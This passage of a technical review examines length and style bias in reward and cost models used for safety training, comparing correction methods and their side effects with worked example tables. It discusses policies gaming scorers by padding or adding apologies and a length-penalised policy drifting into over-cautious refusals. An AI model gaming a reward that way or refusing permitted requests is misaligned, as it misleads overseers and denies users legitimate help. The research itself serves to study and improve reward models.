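A mean shift also depends on the cost model's scale. Fein and colleagues avoided this by counting ranking errors. For each of many school mathematics questions, they had a language model write a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a verbose version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. The same test for harm would use a harmful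 response, a padded copy that adds nothing usable, and a harmless response. A cost model without a length bias should assign the harmful response a higher cost than the harmless one equally often, whether or not the harmful response is padded.

### Comparing refusals with refusals

A stratified plot, which shows refusals and compliant answers separately, can reveal where a gap comes from. In this invented example, three policies respond to the same 100 harmful prompts.

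| Policy | Refusals | Mean cost of refusals | Mean cost of compliant answers | Overall mean cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70 | −3.5 | 1.0 | −2.15 |
| B | 70 | −3.0 | 1.0 | −1.80 |
| C | 80 | −3.0 | 1.0 | −2.20 |

On an ordinary plot, A and C look about equally safe, and both look safer than B. But A looks safer than B only because its refusals get better scores, while C looks safer because it refuses ten more requests. If people find nothing harmful in any of the refusals, only C is actually safer than B. Plotting the two means alone would hide C's real advantage, so the plot must also show the share of refusals.

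Sorting responses by refusal phrases would bring back the problem the plot is meant to solve, so a response that refuses and then helps has to count as compliant. Policies may also refuse different prompts. If C refuses the ten most dangerous requests that B answers, C's remaining answers concern milder requests and may have a lower mean cost for that reason alone. Comparing two policies only on prompts that both refused, or that both answered, removes this difference. Style can still affect the scores within each group, so the matched versions are still needed.

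*ODIN* (2024) applied a similar idea to length. It trained many policies with different settings, plotted each policy's score from an automatic judge against its mean response length, and compared training methods at equal lengths. Researchers could plot cost against length in the same way, at least for compliant answers.

### Training a reward model to ignore length

*ODIN* is also an early correction of the reward model itself. Instead of a single number, the network in *ODIN* returns two, a quality reward Q and a length reward L, and their sum has to predict the human choices. An extra term in the loss separates them:

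|corr(Q, length)| − corr(L, length)

Here corr is the correlation over a batch of training examples. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when Q is uncorrelated with length and L is perfectly correlated with it. The developers then discard L and train the policy on Q alone. In their experiments, this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. At equal lengths, the policies also scored better than policies trained with a simple length penalty.

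A correlation of zero doesn't rule out a length effect. If responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens get rewards of 1, 0 and 1, the correlation is zero even though length determines the reward.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fitted a curve relating reward to response length. They first trained an ordinary reward model and let it acquire a length bias. They then trained a small second network to predict the reward from response length alone. After that, the reward model continued to learn from human choices, with a penalty for correlation between its rewards and the second network's predictions. Training alternated between the two networks every eight steps, so the curve was updated as the reward model changed. Reward rose almost linearly with length for short responses, levelled off for longer ones and in some cases fell slightly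 for the longest.

The correction made the reward model less accurate on pairs in which people preferred the longer response and more accurate on the others. Overall accuracy fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues argue that this doesn't make the model less able to identify the better response, because people preferred the longer response in 58% of the test pairs, so a rule that always picks the longer one would be right 58% of the time. That is a fair point, but accuracy could also have fallen because the model lost some real information along with the length shortcut.

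Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, set a stricter condition. They sort responses into bins by length and penalise any difference in score distribution between bins, rather than only a trend. They want a reward that would stay the same if only a response's length changed, and they acknowledge that their condition is necessary for this but not sufficient. Suppose padding lowers any response's harmfulness score by 1, but the longer responses in the data happen to be more harmful and deserve a score 1 higher. The two effects cancel, so the distributions can match at every length, but a policy can still lower its score by padding.

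*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the network's internal representation of a response into two parts and computes the reward from only the first. The second is meant to absorb features such as length and flattery. An additional output is trained to predict the reward from the second part, which is itself trained to make that prediction fail. The experiments cover mathematics and dialogue.

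### Removing length from a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. Just before its final layer, a reward model represents each response as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for the verbose correct answers and for the concise ones, and took the difference between the averages as the direction for length. They then removed this direction from the representation h of every response:

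h′ = h − (p · h) p

Here p is the direction, scaled to length 1. For example, if h = (3, 4) and p = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), so the first number can no longer affect the reward.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on RewardBench2, a benchmark of preference judgements that includes safety. The oldest, which is built on the language model DeBERTa, strongly preferred long responses. The rank correlation between its rewards and response length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 after the correction. For the four newer models the correlation rose, though only one of the increases was clearly larger than the margin of error. Fein and colleagues regard a rise as the right direction, since several of these models had penalised verbose answers in the matched comparisons. But the newer models' correlations with length were already positive before the correction, between 0.27 and 0.47. Anyone relying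 on those correlations would have diagnosed a bias towards long responses and, by correcting for it, made the penalty on verbosity worse.

Mean accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, so the intervention reduced overall quality only slightly. That average doesn't show how safety judgements changed.

The same technique failed on sycophancy, because removing a direction for agreement could not reduce agreement with users' mistakes without also reducing helpful agreement or causing other problems. Apologies may be similarly hard to isolate in a cost model. A direction calculated from responses with and without an apology might also represent refusal, and removing it could then raise the cost scores of genuine refusals.

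### Why a corrected score can still fail

A correction can remove the length correlation from a test set and still leave a length bias where people use the score. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows this with a method that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. The method fits a curve of reward against length over a whole collection of responses and subtracts the curve from the rewards. On the same five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037.

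The researchers then had each reward model select the best of 64 responses to each of 512 general instructions. The table shows the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt. It also shows how often an automatic judge, with an adjustment for length, preferred the corrected model's selections to the original model's. A win rate of 50% means no change.

| | DeBERTa | AllenAI Llama 8B | Skywork Llama 8B | Skywork Qwen 8B | Skywork Qwen 0.6B |
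| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation, no correction | 0.168 | −0.061 | 0.134 | 0.065 | 0.088 |
| Correlation, length direction removed | 0.005 | −0.011 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 0.041 |
| Correlation, curve subtracted | 0.048 | −0.099 | −0.065 | −0.138 | −0.228 |
| Win rate, length direction removed | 54.4% | 46.2% | 51.5% | 51.7% | 51.8% |
| Win rate, curve subtracted | 50.4% | 48.7% | 50.1% | 48.2% | 51.2% |

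Subtracting the curve strengthened the correlation between length and score on three of the four newer reward models, and shorter responses tended to score higher on all three. On mathematics questions, the correlation became stronger on all four models, and longer responses tended to score higher. After the subtraction, the AllenAI model's selections were correct 67.9% of the time, down from 71.5%.

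This is because selection compares responses to one prompt, whereas the curve also reflects differences between prompts. In a made-up example with two prompts and two responses to each, a straight line fitted to all four responses rises by about 0.95 for every 100 tokens. The last column shows the rewards after subtracting that slope.

| Prompt | Length in tokens | Reward | Corrected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
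| First | 100 | 1.0 | 3.37 |
| First | 200 | 1.1 | 2.52 |
| Second | 500 | 5.0 | 3.58 |
| Second | 600 | 5.1 | 2.73 |

The slope is steep mainly because responses to the second prompt are both longer and better rewarded. Among responses to the same prompt, an extra 100 tokens originally raised the reward by only 0.1. After the correction, they lower it by 0.85. The overall correlation between length and reward is now exactly zero, but within each prompt the corrected reward strongly favors shorter responses.

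Removing the length direction did better on most models, but it made the AllenAI model's selections clearly worse. Three of the five researchers who ran this comparison had helped develop the direction method, and they tested the rival method at only one strength, without tuning it. Most differences in win rate are small. The experiment is therefore better evidence against relying on the overall correlation than for choosing one correction over the other.

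Penalising length during training can cause a different failure by making the model overconfident. In another experiment from *Reward Bias Substitution*, the researchers trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted a penalty for every token. With the strongest penalty, mean length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's expressed confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. The researchers attribute the changes to shorter responses leaving out expressions of doubt and to reward models favouring confident answers. They tested only one policy model and one reward model, and the results varied considerably between runs.

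The paper also cites an experiment by Miao and colleagues (2025) in which a policy trained with a length penalty drifted towards over-cautious refusals. The evidence consists of examples, with no comparison to an unpenalised policy, but it suggests a risk for safety training, where correcting a cost model for length might lead a policy to exploit apologies more.

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no benchmark of fixed responses can rule out such failures. In the proof, a score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes length. The effect on quality depends on the covariance between length and quality in the policy's own responses. With the penalty for drifting from the starting model set to 1, quality rises by 0.5 if the covariance is −0.5 and falls by 0.5 if it is +0.5, but the benchmark gives the same results in both cases.

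The paper surveys 30 published works on bias correction, and none reports enough to show that a bias was removed without another replacing it. The paper recommends using the corrected score to select responses or train a policy, starting from at least two different policies, and then measuring other features of the results. For a cost model, those features would include apologies, warnings and the refusal rate. People would also need to label the selected responses for harm.

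### When length is evidence of harm

Part of the correlation between length and harm is real, so a harm score that ignores length completely can be worse than one with a length bias.

In the earlier example, a cost model with no length bias scores two refusals and two harmful answers. Someone could still fit a straight line of cost against length and subtract it from the scores.

| Response | Words | Original cost | Cost minus the fitted line |
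| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | 20 | −3 | 0.16 |
| Refusal | 40 | −3 | −0.29 |
| Harmful answer | 180 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Harmful answer | 220 | 1 | −0.39 |

The correlation with length is now zero, and the longest harmful answer has the lowest cost of the four. Fitting a curve instead of a line would be no safer, since a curve could fit the difference between refusals and answers more closely.

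Reward models for helpfulness show some evidence of this kind of damage. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Bu et al., 2025) found that balancing the training data by length and separating length into its own output both lowered overall accuracy. The corrected models also failed more than twice as often on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Something similar could happen with dangerous instructions.

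Correcting for length only among equally harmful responses is one way to avoid removing real differences in harm. One variant of Wang and colleagues' method compares length bins separately for preferred and rejected responses. A cost model could use safety labels instead, matching long refusals to short refusals and long harmful answers to short harmful answers. This would preserve the difference in scores between the two groups, but it could still remove the part of the score that reflects the extra harm of a more detailed answer. Grading the severity of responses would help, as would using padded copies of responses whose harm people have checked.

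The choice of examples matters just as much when removing a direction from a trained network. In the mathematics experiment, Fein and colleagues calculated the direction from verbose and concise answers that were all correct. For the general instructions, they used the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each prompt, without holding the content fixed. With harmful prompts, the second method would often contrast long harmful answers with short refusals, so removing the resulting direction from a cost model could remove much of its ability to recognise harm.

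### A correction that needed an exception for refusals

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) encountered the problem of refusals in practice. Their method estimates how well a response fits its prompt rather than targeting length directly. They reason that style varies from one response to another, while the content that answers the prompt is shared.

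Researchers collected 20,000 prompts with four responses each and trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response. The reconstruction error is low when the response contains much information about the prompt. To test whether the decoder ignores style, they took 300 preferred responses, 100 each from helpfulness, mathematics and safety data, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them in a different style with the same facts. The original had a lower error than the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. However, the decoder did no better than chance at telling preferred responses from rejected ones, so its error can supplement human preferences but not replace them.

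The researchers add the difference in error to the usual comparison of rewards:

loss = −log σ(reward gap + k × error gap)

Each gap is the preferred response's value minus the rejected one's, and k sets the strength of the correction. If the preferred response has the lower error, the second term is negative, so the reward model must learn a larger reward gap to compensate.

A refusal has the opposite effect, because it may look off-topic next to a harmful answer that does what the user asked. Suppose the reward gap is still 0, the error gap is 2 and k is 1. The pair pushes the two rewards apart with a strength of 1 − σ(0) = 0.5 without the correction, but only 1 − σ(2) = 0.12 with it, so the reward model learns less than a quarter as much from an example in which people preferred the refusal. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the correction off for any pair whose error gap is above a threshold.

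With this exception in place, accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning, rose from 83.22% to 86.83% for the larger of the two reward models. The gain is for all subjects combined, so it doesn't show how well the exception works for safety. To work in a cost model, the method would need more than this exception. A response that closely fits a harmful request is usually more dangerous, so rewarding a close fit would push the cost in the wrong direction.

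### Which corrections have faced a test on harm?

Most of these methods come from research on general reward models. Only the corrections for guard models and LLM judges have been tested directly on safety verdicts.

| Correction | Scorer | Evidence on harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate length output, *ODIN* | Reward model | None, tested on general quality |
| Fitted curve, Zhao and colleagues | Reward model | None, tested on general quality and following instructions |
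| Matching length bins, Wang and colleagues | Reward model | None, tested on sycophancy, length, concept and discrimination biases |
| Divided representation, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* | Reward model | None, tested on mathematics and dialogue |
| Removed direction, Fein and colleagues | Reward model | Indirect, through a benchmark that includes safety |
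| Fit to the prompt, Lu and colleagues | Reward model | Indirect, through a benchmark that includes safety and 100 rewritten safety responses |
| Disabled components, Feng and colleagues | Guard model | Direct, with refusal phrases added to harmful responses |
| Shorter grading prompt, Zhou and colleagues | LLM judge | Direct, with texts added to harmful responses and refusals |
| Jury, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant | LLM judges | Direct, with altered copies of responses to safety prompts |

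The nearest equivalent of a jury for cost models would be to average the scores of several, but models trained on similar labels would probably share their biases. Disabling components is easier to apply to cost models, because they also have attention heads and neurons. To find those components, researchers could use even the cases in which a refusal phrase changed the cost but not its sign.
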